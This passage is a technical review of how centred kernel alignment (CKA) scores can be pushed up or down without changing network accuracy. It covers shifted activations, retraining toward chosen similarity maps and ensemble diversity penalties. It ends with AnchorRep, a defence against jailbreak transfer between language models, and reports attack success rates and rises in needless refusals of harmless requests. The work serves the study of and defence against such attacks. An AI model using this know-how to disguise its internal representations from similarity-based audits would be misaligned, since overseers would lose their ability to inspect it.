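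$$\mathrm{CKA}(t)=\frac{32+8t+2t^2}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt{16+2t^2+(4+2t+0.75t^2)^2}}$$

| Shift $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

### The limit and what sets it

For the general case, let $X$ be a centred representation of $n$ inputs. A share $\rho$ of the inputs stays in place, and $m$ is the mean of their activation vectors. The rest move a distance $c$ along a unit vector $v$, which produces the copy $Y$. Davari and colleagues' theorem is

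$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$$

They prove it by expanding the dot product of every pair of inputs. A shorter route leads to the same formula:

1. Let $a$ be a column with the entry $\rho$ for each input that moves and $-(1-\rho)$ for each input that stays. After centring, the copy is $Y=X+c\,av^\top$.
2. The copy's table of dot products is $YY^\top=XX^\top+c\,(Xva^\top+av^\top X^\top)+c^2aa^\top$. When $c$ is large, the last term swamps the others, and the table records little except which inputs moved.
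3. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables, so the factor $c^2$ cancels and the limit is $a^\top XX^\top a\,/\,(\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|a\|^2)$.
4. Because $X$ is centred, $X^\top a=-n\rho\,m$. Also, $\|a\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$, and the definition of the participation ratio gives $\|XX^\top\|_F=n\cdot\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2/\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$. Substituting these yields the theorem.

In the four-photograph example, three photographs stay, so $\rho/(1-\rho)=3$. The mean of their vectors is $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, which has a squared length of 2/9. This is 1/9 of the mean squared length of all four vectors, which is 2. The participation ratio is 2, so the limit is $3\times\tfrac19\times\sqrt2=0.47$, as in the table.

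The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the number of inputs that stay for each one that moves. The ratio $\|m\|^2/\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2$ measures how far the centre of the unmoved group lies from the centre of all the inputs, relative to a typical input's distance. Either quantity can mislead on its own. If only a few inputs move, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is very large, but the unmoved group then contains nearly all the inputs, so its centre lies close to the overall centre and the product can still be tiny. Davari and colleagues state the theorem for $\rho\le\tfrac12$ and then show that it also holds for larger $\rho$, because the moved and unmoved groups can swap roles in the formula.

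The product of these two factors is the share $b$ of the representation's total variance that lies between the two groups rather than within them. The limit is then $b\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$. This limit is low when the split between moved and unmoved inputs has little to do with how the original activations vary.

Most networks train with weight decay, which keeps activations small. Davari and colleagues give this as one reason to expect a small limit in practice, but it isn't one, because shrinking all the activations shrinks $\|m\|^2$ and $\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2$ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The limit depends on which inputs move, as the following cases derived from the theorem show.

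| Original representation | Inputs that move | Limit of CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters | One cluster | 1 |
| Ten tight, equally spaced classes of equal size | One class | 0.33 |
| 10,000 inputs, participation ratio 10 | A random subset of any size | about 0.0003 |
| 10,000 inputs, participation ratio 10 | One typical input | about 0.0003 |

With two tight clusters, CKA reflects only the split between them. Moving one cluster changes the distance between them, which only changes the scale, and CKA does not depend on scale. With ten classes, the original table also includes the differences among the nine classes that stay, and a large shift makes those differences negligible by comparison.

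Shifting a random subset of images gives CKA a far lower limit than shifting all the trucks, but a trained classifier can shift the trucks much more easily. The easiest shifts for a network to produce are therefore not the ones that lower CKA the most.

One of the two special cases that Davari and colleagues highlight is a single outlier, where the two representations are identical except for the position of one input. The limit of CKA is then roughly $1/n$ times the square root of the participation ratio, which is practically 0 for any large test set.

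The other case concerns two groups of inputs that a plane separates. Let $w$ be the vector perpendicular to the plane, and move one group along any $v$ with $\langle w,v\rangle=0$. Then

$$\langle w,\,x+cv\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle$$

for every input $x$ in that group. No input gets any closer to the plane, so the same linear classifier sorts both versions of the data with the same margin, which is the gap between the plane and the nearest points. Classical learning theory associates wide margins with good performance on new data. Davari and colleagues argue that two representations with the same separating plane and the same margin are similar in a way that matters, and that CKA fails to capture this. The argument is sound, but the size of the drop still depends on $b$. If the two groups are tight clusters, CKA stays at 1.

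### How far the activations have to move

The theorem describes an infinite shift. To find out how large a finite one must be, suppose that the inputs move along a direction in which the original activations do not vary at all, such as a neuron that used to be silent. Then $Xv=0$, the middle term in step 2 disappears, and the copy's table is exactly $XX^\top+c^2aa^\top$. Write $\ell$ for the limit in the theorem and $r$ for the typical length of an activation vector, so that $r^2$ is the mean squared length. This calculation, which goes beyond the paper by Davari and colleagues, gives

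$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1+\kappa\ell}{\sqrt{1+2\kappa\ell+\kappa^2}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{c^2}{r^2}\,\rho(1-\rho)\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$$

For one outlier among many inputs, $\rho(1-\rho)$ is about $1/n$ and $\ell$ is close to 0, so CKA is about $1/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$. It reaches one half when $\kappa=\sqrt3$, at a distance of

$$c\approx\frac{3^{1/4}\sqrt n\;r}{\dim_{PR}(X)^{1/4}}$$

With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 10, CKA is still 0.9 when the outlier has moved $39r$, falls to one half at about $74r$, and reaches 0.1 at $177r$. A participation ratio of 10 is plausible for a late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, since Kornblith and colleagues found that two such networks shared roughly ten dimensions. The direction in which the outlier moves makes only a modest difference. If ten directions share all the variance equally and the outlier moves along one of them, CKA reaches one half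 at about $68r$.

Moving one image out of 10,000 can thus halve the score, but only if it ends up some seventy times further out than a typical image. Larger groups need much smaller shifts. Moving a random tenth of the inputs by about $2.5r$ halves CKA, as does moving a random half by about $1.5r$. With ten tight classes, where CKA cannot fall below a third, one class has to move about $4.2r$ to halve it. An outlier at $74r$ would be obvious in a plot of the activations. A class moved by a few typical lengths is less conspicuous, since classes in a trained network normally lie some distance apart.

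Small shifts have almost no effect on CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a paper on how instructions at the start of a prompt alter a language model's computations, proves in its supplement that if a small change $E$ turns one representation into another, the terms proportional to $E$ cancel between the numerator and denominator of the CKA formula, leaving only an effect of second order in $E$. For a shift along a direction without variance, the second-order part vanishes too. In that case $\kappa$ is proportional to $c^2$ and CKA falls by about $\kappa^2(1-\ell^2)/2$, so the loss grows with the fourth power of the distance. An outlier at $10r$ in the example above lowers CKA by only 0.0005. CKA can therefore stay near 1 after many modest changes, and an extreme change to a few inputs can outweigh all the rest.

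These results hold for the standard estimate of CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this estimate approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, when a layer has many more neurons than there are probe inputs. It recommends a debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1 and leaves out each input's dot product with itself. If one input moves along a direction in which nothing else varies, only its dot product with itself changes, so debiased CKA stays at exactly 1. If two inputs make the same move, debiased CKA falls, because their dot product with each other becomes huge. In the example with 10,000 inputs, moving two inputs this way by about $62r$ halves the debiased score.

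Adding noise can lower CKA, as a shift can. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses a copy of a representation in which a large random vector is added to each input's activations, with a different vector for each input instead of a shared one. If the noise has enough dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input is similar only to itself. The CKA between the original and the noisy copy is then at most of the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $P$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number of dimensions the original occupies. With ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.03, even though the noisy copy still contains the whole original.

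### Raising the score with a shared shift

The same algebra shows that shifting activations can also raise CKA. Shifting the same subset of inputs far enough in two unrelated representations makes the term $c^2aa^\top$ outweigh everything else in both tables, so the tables become proportional to each other and CKA approaches 1. The directions need not match, and the layers can have different numbers of neurons. This too is a calculation from the formula, not a published experiment.

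In the toy example, suppose network A has only the cat-or-truck neuron and network B has only the day-or-night neuron. Their CKA is 0. Suppose each network also gets an extra neuron whose activation is $t$ for the daytime cat and 0 for the other three photographs, and whose output weights are 0. CKA rises to 0.52 when $t=2$, to 0.92 when $t=4$ and to 0.997 when $t=10$. Network A still sorts the photographs by subject and network B by time of day, so their two-way answers still match on only two of the four photographs.

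In larger representations, if CKA starts at $s_0$ and the subset has little to do with the original structure of either layer, the score after a shift of strength $\kappa$ in both is about

$$\frac{s_0+\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}$$

An outlier at $74r$ would halve the CKA between a network and its own unshifted version. When two unrelated networks share that outlier, their CKA rises from 0 to 0.75, and at $97r$ it reaches 0.9. As before, a larger group requires a much smaller shift. Shifting a random tenth of the inputs by about $3.2r$ raises the CKA to 0.9.

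Someone who can alter only one of the two networks has less control over their CKA. As the shift in that network grows, its CKA with the untouched network approaches the limit $\ell$ from the theorem, with $b$ and the participation ratio taken from the untouched network. For example, if the untouched layer has ten tight, equally spaced classes, shifting one of those classes in an unrelated network raises the CKA between the two networks from 0 to a third. Raising it further requires changing the altered network's activations to match the largest patterns of variation in the untouched one.

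### Experiments with shifted activations

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points at random from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose centre lay 1.1 away along the first axis, which left a gap of 0.1 between the cubes. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances between points within each cube stayed the same, but CKA between the original and modified data quickly dropped below 0.2.

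The theorem predicts a limit of about 0.11 here. The variance is spread over nearly all 1,000 dimensions, so the participation ratio is close to 1,000, but the split between the cubes accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance. The finite-shift formula gives a halfway point at a distance of about 5 and a CKA of 0.2 at about 11. A typical point lies about 9 from the centre of the data, so the shift does not have to be extreme. However, the example favours a large drop because the two cubes were hardly distinct before the shift. CKA would have stayed higher if the split between the groups had already accounted for much of the variance.

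CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth $\sigma$ was equal to the median distance between points or half of it. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 times the median, the score did not change, but in this data that is probably an artefact. In 1,000 dimensions nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, and the narrow kernel gives each pair a similarity of about $\exp(-12.5)$, or 0.000004. The resulting table of similarities shows only that each point resembles itself, and almost any other cloud of scattered points would produce the same table. Davari and colleagues warn that such a narrow kernel may capture only trivial relationships. They point to Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, in which RBF CKA found the right layer 80.6% of the time with this bandwidth, compared with 99.1% at 0.4 times the median and 99.3% at 0.8 times.

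The theorem does not cover the RBF kernel, but Davari and colleagues suggest a way to extend it. The kernel is a dot product in an implicit space, so one could look for changes to the activations that act as translations there. This can only partly work. Each input has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, which places all inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in the implicit space, and no input can move further than $\sqrt2$ from where it started. With $\sigma$ equal to the median distance, $\sqrt2$ is a little over twice the typical length of a centred vector. A large group of inputs can lower the score by moving within that range, as the cubes did, but a single outlier among thousands cannot.

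In a second experiment, this time with real activations, Davari and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded its last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. They fitted a support vector machine, which finds planes that separate the classes with wide margins, and it classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the activations for all images of one class in a direction that crossed none of these planes, and repeated this for each class. On average, CKA between the original and moved activations quickly fell to about 0, but a linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

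For the average CKA to fall below 0.05, most of the variance in this layer must have been within classes. With ten classes of equal size, the average limit over all classes is $f\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}/9$, where $f$ is the share of variance that lies between classes. An average below 0.05 therefore requires $f$ to be less than 0.45 even if a single direction carries all the variance, and less than 0.14 if the participation ratio is 10. If the classes had contracted to tight clusters, the same shift would probably have left CKA well above 0. The average limit would be 1/3 if those clusters were also equally spaced.

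Davari and colleagues also moved one image at a time and averaged the results over ten images. CKA again fell a long way, but they acknowledge that they had to move each image relatively far. The factor $\sqrt n$ in the formula, which is 100 for 10,000 images, explains why.

In both parts of this experiment, the researchers edited the recorded activations and left the network's weights unchanged. To show that behaviour was unchanged, they measured the accuracy of a separate linear classifier on the edited activations, not the outputs of a working network. In a working network, the output would be certain to stay the same only if the shift followed a direction that the later layers ignore, and the earlier layers would also have to be able to produce that shift.

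### Random invertible maps

Davari and colleagues also tried a change their theorem does not cover. They multiplied the artificial data by a random invertible matrix $M$, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_M$. They had expected CKA to fall only slightly, since the inverse of $M$ can undo the change, but they report that it dropped to 0 even for small values of $\mu$ and $\sigma_M$.

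CKA depends on the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma_M$, not on the overall size of the entries, because multiplying $M$ by a constant does not affect CKA. For data spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, which is nearly true of the cubes, a rough calculation puts CKA at $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, when $\mu=0$. When $\mu=\sigma_M$, it is about $2/\sqrt d$, or 0.06 for $d=1{,}000$. With a nonzero mean, every new neuron contains the same large sum of all the old ones, and this sum dominates the copy. The matrix is still invertible, but it stretches one direction far more than the others. This stretching drives CKA toward 0, whereas a random invertible map without the shared sum leaves it moderately high.

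Simpler changes can also alter CKA. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating features is enough to drive linear CKA towards 0. Suppose two networks both have the cat-or-truck neuron and the day-or-night neuron at equal strength, so their CKA is 1. If we replace the cat-or-truck neuron in one network with ten identical copies, do the same to the day-or-night neuron in the other, and divide the copies' outgoing weights by ten, neither network's output changes, but their CKA falls to $20/101$, or about 0.20.

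Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Kornblith and colleagues use a theorem to argue against full invariance, but Davari and colleagues reply that the theorem's condition on layer width often isn't met. Small networks and the last layers of large ones commonly have far fewer neurons than the test set has images, and Davari and colleagues see no reason to dismiss the invariance in those cases.

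## Training a network towards a chosen similarity map

In the experiments with shifted activations, Davari and colleagues edited recorded activations without changing the networks. They also retrained image classifiers to produce activations with different CKA scores. They chose a CKA map, trained a classifier until its own map resembled the chosen one, and measured how much accuracy it lost. The loss was usually less than one percentage point.

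### The map loss

The CKA formula contains only sums, products and square roots, so it is possible to calculate how a small change to any weight would change a network's CKA scores. Gradient descent can then push the scores towards a target in the same way that it normally reduces classification errors. Davari and colleagues took a trained network $f_{\theta^*}$, picked a target map $M^{\text{target}}$, and searched for new weights $\theta$ that minimise

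$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(X),f_\theta(X)\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\bigl(M_\theta[i,j]-M^{\text{target}}[i,j]\bigr)$$

The first term, the distillation loss, compares the outputs of the new network with those of the original on the same training images $X$, and is smallest when they match. The sum in the second term, the map loss, adds up the $\ln\cosh$ of the gap between the current and target CKA for every pair of layers. For a small gap $d$, $\ln\cosh d$ is about $d^2/2$. Gaps between CKA values are seldom larger than 1, so the map loss behaves much like a squared error.

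The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters compared with the outputs. Suppose that all 56 off-diagonal entries of an eight-layer map miss their targets by 0.1. The map loss is then about 0.28. Davari and colleagues start with $\lambda=500$, which turns 0.28 into 140, far more than the distillation loss is likely to contribute. During training, the following rule adjusts $\lambda$ at every step:

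$$\lambda\leftarrow\begin{cases}0.8\,\lambda & \text{if } a_0-a_1>\eta\\ \lambda/0.8 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_0$ is the original network's accuracy, $a_1$ is the current accuracy on validation images (images kept out of training), and $\eta$ is the largest drop the researchers will tolerate. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.5 points and accuracy falls from 85.9% to 85.0%, the drop is too large, so $\lambda$ goes from 500 to 400 and the outputs count for more. If accuracy then recovers to 85.6%, $\lambda$ goes back to 500. Three reductions in a row roughly halve $\lambda$.

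Because $\lambda$ keeps growing as long as accuracy is acceptable, training pushes the map towards its target until accuracy drops to the limit. The small accuracy losses therefore partly reflect the tolerance the researchers chose. Davari and colleagues state that they chose a small tolerance for the picture-shaped target maps described below, and that a larger one brings the map closer to its target but lowers accuracy. How closely the map can match its target within the tolerance is more informative than the size of the accuracy loss.

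Davari and colleagues saved memory by estimating CKA from small batches of images, using the debiased version described in the previous section. A single outlier may not affect that version, so the simplest way for training to change the score is to move the representations of a group of images.

Second, they used a temperature of 0.2 in the distillation loss. In the usual definition, the label scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 exaggerates the network's confidence. If "cat" scores one point more than "dog" and no other label is plausible, the probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at 0.2. The loss therefore depends mainly on agreement about the top label and only slightly on differences among the less likely ones.

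### Accuracy after the change

The main test network has eight convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final classification layer. It labels 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Davari and colleagues retrained it for 30 epochs towards each of three targets: high CKA between the first and last layers, high CKA between all layers, and low CKA between all layers. They repeated this with RBF kernels and with a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

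| Network and CKA version | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, linear, trained on true labels instead of the original's outputs | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
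| Convolutional, RBF, $\sigma$ = 0.8 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer, linear | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Convolutional, linear, tested on corrupted images | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 65.5 |

A half-point drop in accuracy means 50 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Raising the scores never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Lowering them all had a similarly small effect on the convolutional network with linear CKA, but in other cases the drop could be much larger. The vision transformer's error rate rose from 11.3% to 14.8%, an increase of nearly a third, although Davari and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal. The $\lambda$ rule is supposed to prevent drops of this size, so either the tolerance was wider in these runs or the networks had not recovered by the end of training.

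The last row of the table comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Davari and colleagues trained the networks only on clean images. Average accuracy over 18 kinds of corruption fell by at most half a point.

They also drew five target maps, each an eight-by-eight grid of values, showing a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The retrained networks' maps closely resembled the pictures, and their accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%. The experiment shows that the method can do more than raise or lower all the scores together, although such maps are obviously not the result of ordinary training.

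*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reports that the CKA map of a very wide or deep network often contains a large block of consecutive layers that are all similar to one another. In a more realistic test, Davari and colleagues trained wide versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, and of a plainer VGG-style convolutional network, each towards the map of the thin version of the same architecture.

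| Architecture (accuracy of thin network) | Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the thin network's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (93.7%) | ×2 | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34 | ×4 | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34 | ×5 | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| VGG-style (85.9%) | ×2 | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| VGG-style | ×4 | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| VGG-style | ×8 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| VGG-style | ×10 | 92.3% | 92.0% |

The blocks disappeared, and the maps became nearly identical to the thin network's. The widest VGG-style network kept an accuracy of 92.0% even though its map resembled that of a network with 85.9% accuracy. A wide network therefore does not need the block pattern to be accurate. The experiment does not show why ordinary training produces the pattern.

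Retraining might have changed the maps only for pictures like those in CIFAR-10. To check, Davari and colleagues computed new maps for the thin, original wide and retrained ResNet-34s using Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue that look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The retrained networks' maps still resembled the thin network's map, so changing the probe inputs is not a reliable way to expose this kind of manipulation. However, the comparison was made by eye and covers only the imitation of a thin network. The picture-shaped maps are much less natural and might not carry over as well to new inputs.

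### How training raised the scores

The map loss specifies the similarity scores but not how the network should reach them. Davari and colleagues had retrained a convolutional network to make all its layers similar. To see how training had done this, they plotted the last hidden layer along its two largest principal components. In the original network, the images ranged from roughly −40 to 40 along the first component. After retraining, part of a single class lay far from all the other images, and the range extended to about 150.

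This looks like the subset translation in the paper's theorem, although no term in the loss requires one. The theorem concerns a shift that lowers CKA, but here the scores rose. That fits the shared shift from the previous section, where the same images lie far from the rest in both layers. The simplest explanation for high scores across the whole map would be that the same images also moved in the earlier layers, but the plot covers only the last hidden layer, so it doesn't show whether they did.

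The shift also explains how the network could keep its accuracy, because part of a class can move along the many ignored directions in the last hidden layer. Davari and colleagues do not show a similar plot for the network with dissimilar layers.

Making all layers dissimilar is a harder problem, because one displaced group cannot solve it. Each layer needs a different dominant pattern. In a transformer, every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the earlier patterns remain unless a later block cancels them. Suppose that no block cancels anything and each one adds a single new pattern unrelated to those before it. If $K_\ell$ is the table of dot products after block $\ell$, the CKA formula gives

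$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell,\ell+1)=\frac{\|K_\ell\|_F}{\|K_{\ell+1}\|_F}$$

To lower CKA between neighbouring blocks to 0.3, each block has to make the table 3.3 times larger, which means activations about 1.8 times larger. Over the seven steps between eight blocks, the activations grow by a factor of about 68. This growth is one possible reason why the vision transformer lost 3.5 points when its blocks had to differ and at most 0.4 when they had to match. The calculation is not from the paper, and it simplifies a real transformer.

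### Limits on the values

Davari and colleagues' claims grew stronger over time. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (2022), a workshop paper, says that heavy manipulation is possible "in some cases". A later workshop version, *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, and the abstract of the full paper say "in many cases". The full paper's conclusion says that they can make CKA values "arbitrarily low/high" while preserving the network's behaviour.

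The experiments support the "high" part of this claim better than the "low" part. For the convolutional network with all layers made dissimilar, the map's colour scale seems to start at about 0.3, whereas the scales of the other maps start at 0. If so, the lowest value in that map is roughly 0.3, even though its values were supposed to be as low as possible. The scales of the picture-shaped targets also start at about 0.3, and those of the resulting maps start between 0.2 and 0.4, so these experiments did not test whether training could produce a score near 0. The vision transformer's scale runs from 0 to 1, so it can't be used to tell the lowest value in that map. A range from about 0.3 to 1 is wide enough to change most conclusions someone might draw from a map, but it does not include every possible score.

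Some target maps are impossible for any network to match. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, and these angles obey the triangle inequality. If layers 1 and 2 have a CKA of 0.9, the angle between their tables is about 26 degrees. If layers 2 and 3 also have a CKA of 0.9, the angle between layers 1 and 3 can be at most about 52 degrees, so their CKA must be at least about 0.62. No network can therefore match a target map with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for these three pairs. Pictures with sharp edges may well contain such combinations, which could be one reason the networks' maps resemble the pictures without matching them exactly.

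The evidence that behaviour stayed the same is also limited, because Davari and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the retrained and original networks give the same label. The distillation loss should keep disagreement low. But training on the true labels gave almost the same accuracies, and it does not train a network to repeat the original's mistakes. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the retrained networks copied the original or partly learned the task again.

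These networks are also small. The convolutional network has 16 to 64 filters per layer, and the vision transformer has eight blocks with 256 neurons each. All the maps compare layers within one network, whereas researchers often use CKA to compare two networks.

Davari and colleagues say they do not intend to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA, and that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, and give the growing use of open-source pre-trained models as an example.

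### Lowering CKA between networks

Other researchers have trained networks to be less similar to each other, usually to build better ensembles. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, and it works best when they make different mistakes. Independently trained networks tend to fail on the same inputs, so several research groups have added a penalty for similar representations.

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained one ResNet-34 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained a second with a penalty for resembling the first at a chosen layer. For their main penalty, a small linear layer learned to predict the second network's activations from the first's, while the second network learned to label images correctly and make its activations as hard to predict as possible. With this penalty, the middle layers of the two networks became almost completely dissimilar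 by CKA, while the earliest and latest layers changed less. A separate experiment used CKA as the penalty instead.

Cohen's kappa measures shared mistakes. It is 0 if two networks fail on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 100% if they always fail on the same images. Without a penalty, the second network had an accuracy of 94.7% and a kappa of 52.0% with the first. The table shows the results with a penalty weight of 1.

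| Layer with the penalty | Accuracy, prediction penalty | Kappa, prediction penalty | Accuracy, CKA penalty | Kappa, CKA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 45.6% | 94.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 45.5% | 94.8% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 94.4% | 45.4% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| 13 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

Accuracy changed by less than half a point, but the networks shared fewer mistakes, so their behaviour differed in a way that accuracy didn't show. Davari and colleagues' figures don't rule out such a difference. The difference was small compared with the change in the representations. Two networks whose middle layers had almost no similarity by CKA still failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

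The CKA penalty usually reduced shared mistakes less than the prediction penalty did. One likely reason is that a few high-variance directions can determine CKA, so training can lower the score without changing most of what the network computes. The prediction penalty averages over every channel (the output of one filter), so changing only a few directions is less effective.

Wald and colleagues also found that two penalised networks from separate runs, each trained to differ only from its own predecessor, resembled each other even less than they resembled the normally trained networks. There seem to be many ways to move away from the usual solution. But too strong a penalty can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. A third penalty, based on correlation and applied to the first layer, reduced average accuracy to 84.9% at its weakest setting and to 36.7% at its strongest.

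Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, trained all the members of an ensemble together and penalised similarity between each pair. They found CKA awkward to minimise directly. CKA is the cosine of an angle $\phi$, so its slope is $-\sin\phi$, which is nearly 0 when two networks are very similar and the penalty is most needed. They replaced CKA in the penalty with $\phi^{-s}$ for some positive $s$, which grows without limit as the angle shrinks.

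In an ensemble of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, this penalty lowered the average CKA between members from 0.955 to 0.479, while the ensemble's accuracy fell from 96.34% to 96.23%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell further, from 81.81% to 80.72%. These accuracies are for the five networks' combined predictions, so individual members may have lost more accuracy. Smerkous and colleagues gave the first layers a smaller penalty because those layers extract simple features that every member needs. They also warn that too large a penalty on the last layer can damage accuracy.

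This ensemble was designed to recognise unfamiliar images. If its members disagree about an image that does not belong to any class they know, their combined prediction becomes uncertain, which can serve as a warning. Smerkous and colleagues tested how well the ensemble could separate photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, using a score on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The CKA-based penalty alone raised the score from 96.18% to 96.71%. The score reached 99.86% when they also trained the ensemble to be uncertain about artificial outlier images. They intended to change the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar images, so these results do not show that CKA can fall while behaviour stays fixed.

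*Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021) applies the same idea to security. An attacker can often alter a picture slightly so that one classifier mislabels it, and the altered picture may also fool other classifiers. The paper proposes a training method that makes an ensemble's members more diverse. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reports lower average CKA between them than in an unprotected ensemble. The paper overinterprets CKA as a measure of how similar the networks' decision boundaries are, because Yellapragada's cat-and-dog networks gave opposite answers even though their hidden representations were nearly identical by CKA.

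Low CKA does not always make an ensemble more useful either. In his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) compared ensembles trained with a CKA penalty to ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting weights. In image classification, the penalty substantially improved the results of a linear classifier trained on the networks' features and tested on images unlike the training data. He then tried many versions of the penalty in language modelling, but none of the resulting ensembles predicted unfamiliar text better than the ordinary ones.

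### Representation repulsion in language models

The most detailed experiments on changing CKA in large language models come from a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. Attackers can develop a jailbreak on one openly available model and use it on another. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried to stop this by making a model's representations of harmful prompts less similar to those of a second model, which they call the anchor.

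Their reason was a correlation between CKA and the success of transferred attacks. The rank correlation was 0.91 among pairs of models from the same family. Among pairs from different families it was −0.34, so higher similarity went with less successful transfer. Three other similarity measures showed the same reversal. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that shared representations allow attacks to transfer, but the negative correlations are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

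The method adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and lowers CKA between the original and modified models at the middle layer, measured at the last token of each prompt. Other losses steer the model towards refusing harmful prompts and keep its representations and output probabilities for harmless prompts close to the original model's. Wertheizer and colleagues applied this to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and afterwards at most 1.1% of the attacks transferred from other models succeeded. Before training, the rate for Mistral-7B was 36%.

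They also varied the weight of the CKA loss in Mistral-7B while keeping the other losses fixed. The refusal column shows the percentage-point change in how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. MT-Bench is a test of answer quality, scored out of 10.

| CKA weight | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Successful transferred attacks | Change in needless refusals | Change in MT-Bench score |
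|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.963 | 0.0% | +32.4 | −0.29 |
| 0.18 | 0.541 | 0.951 | 0.0% | +76.4 | −1.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.277 | 0.965 | 1.1% | +4.1 | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.142 | 0.5% | +49.0 | −2.34 |

Training a language model with a weight of 0.7 resulted in low CKA on harmful prompts but barely changed CKA and answer quality on harmless ones. A CKA score computed only on harmless text would therefore miss this difference.

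The table gives less support to the claim that lower CKA stops the attacks. Transferred attacks already failed completely without the CKA loss, which Wertheizer and colleagues call the core of the defence. In this experiment, the CKA loss helped only by reducing needless refusals, and it did so at only one of the three weights tested.

The defence's effectiveness also depends on where in the model the CKA loss is applied and how the model is attacked. When Wertheizer and colleagues applied the loss a quarter of the way through the model, Mistral gave garbled answers to 12.2% of harmless requests. When they applied it at 62.5% of the depth, up to 20% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. The defence lowered the success rate of attacks developed directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but attacks that directly alter the model's input vectors still succeeded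 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

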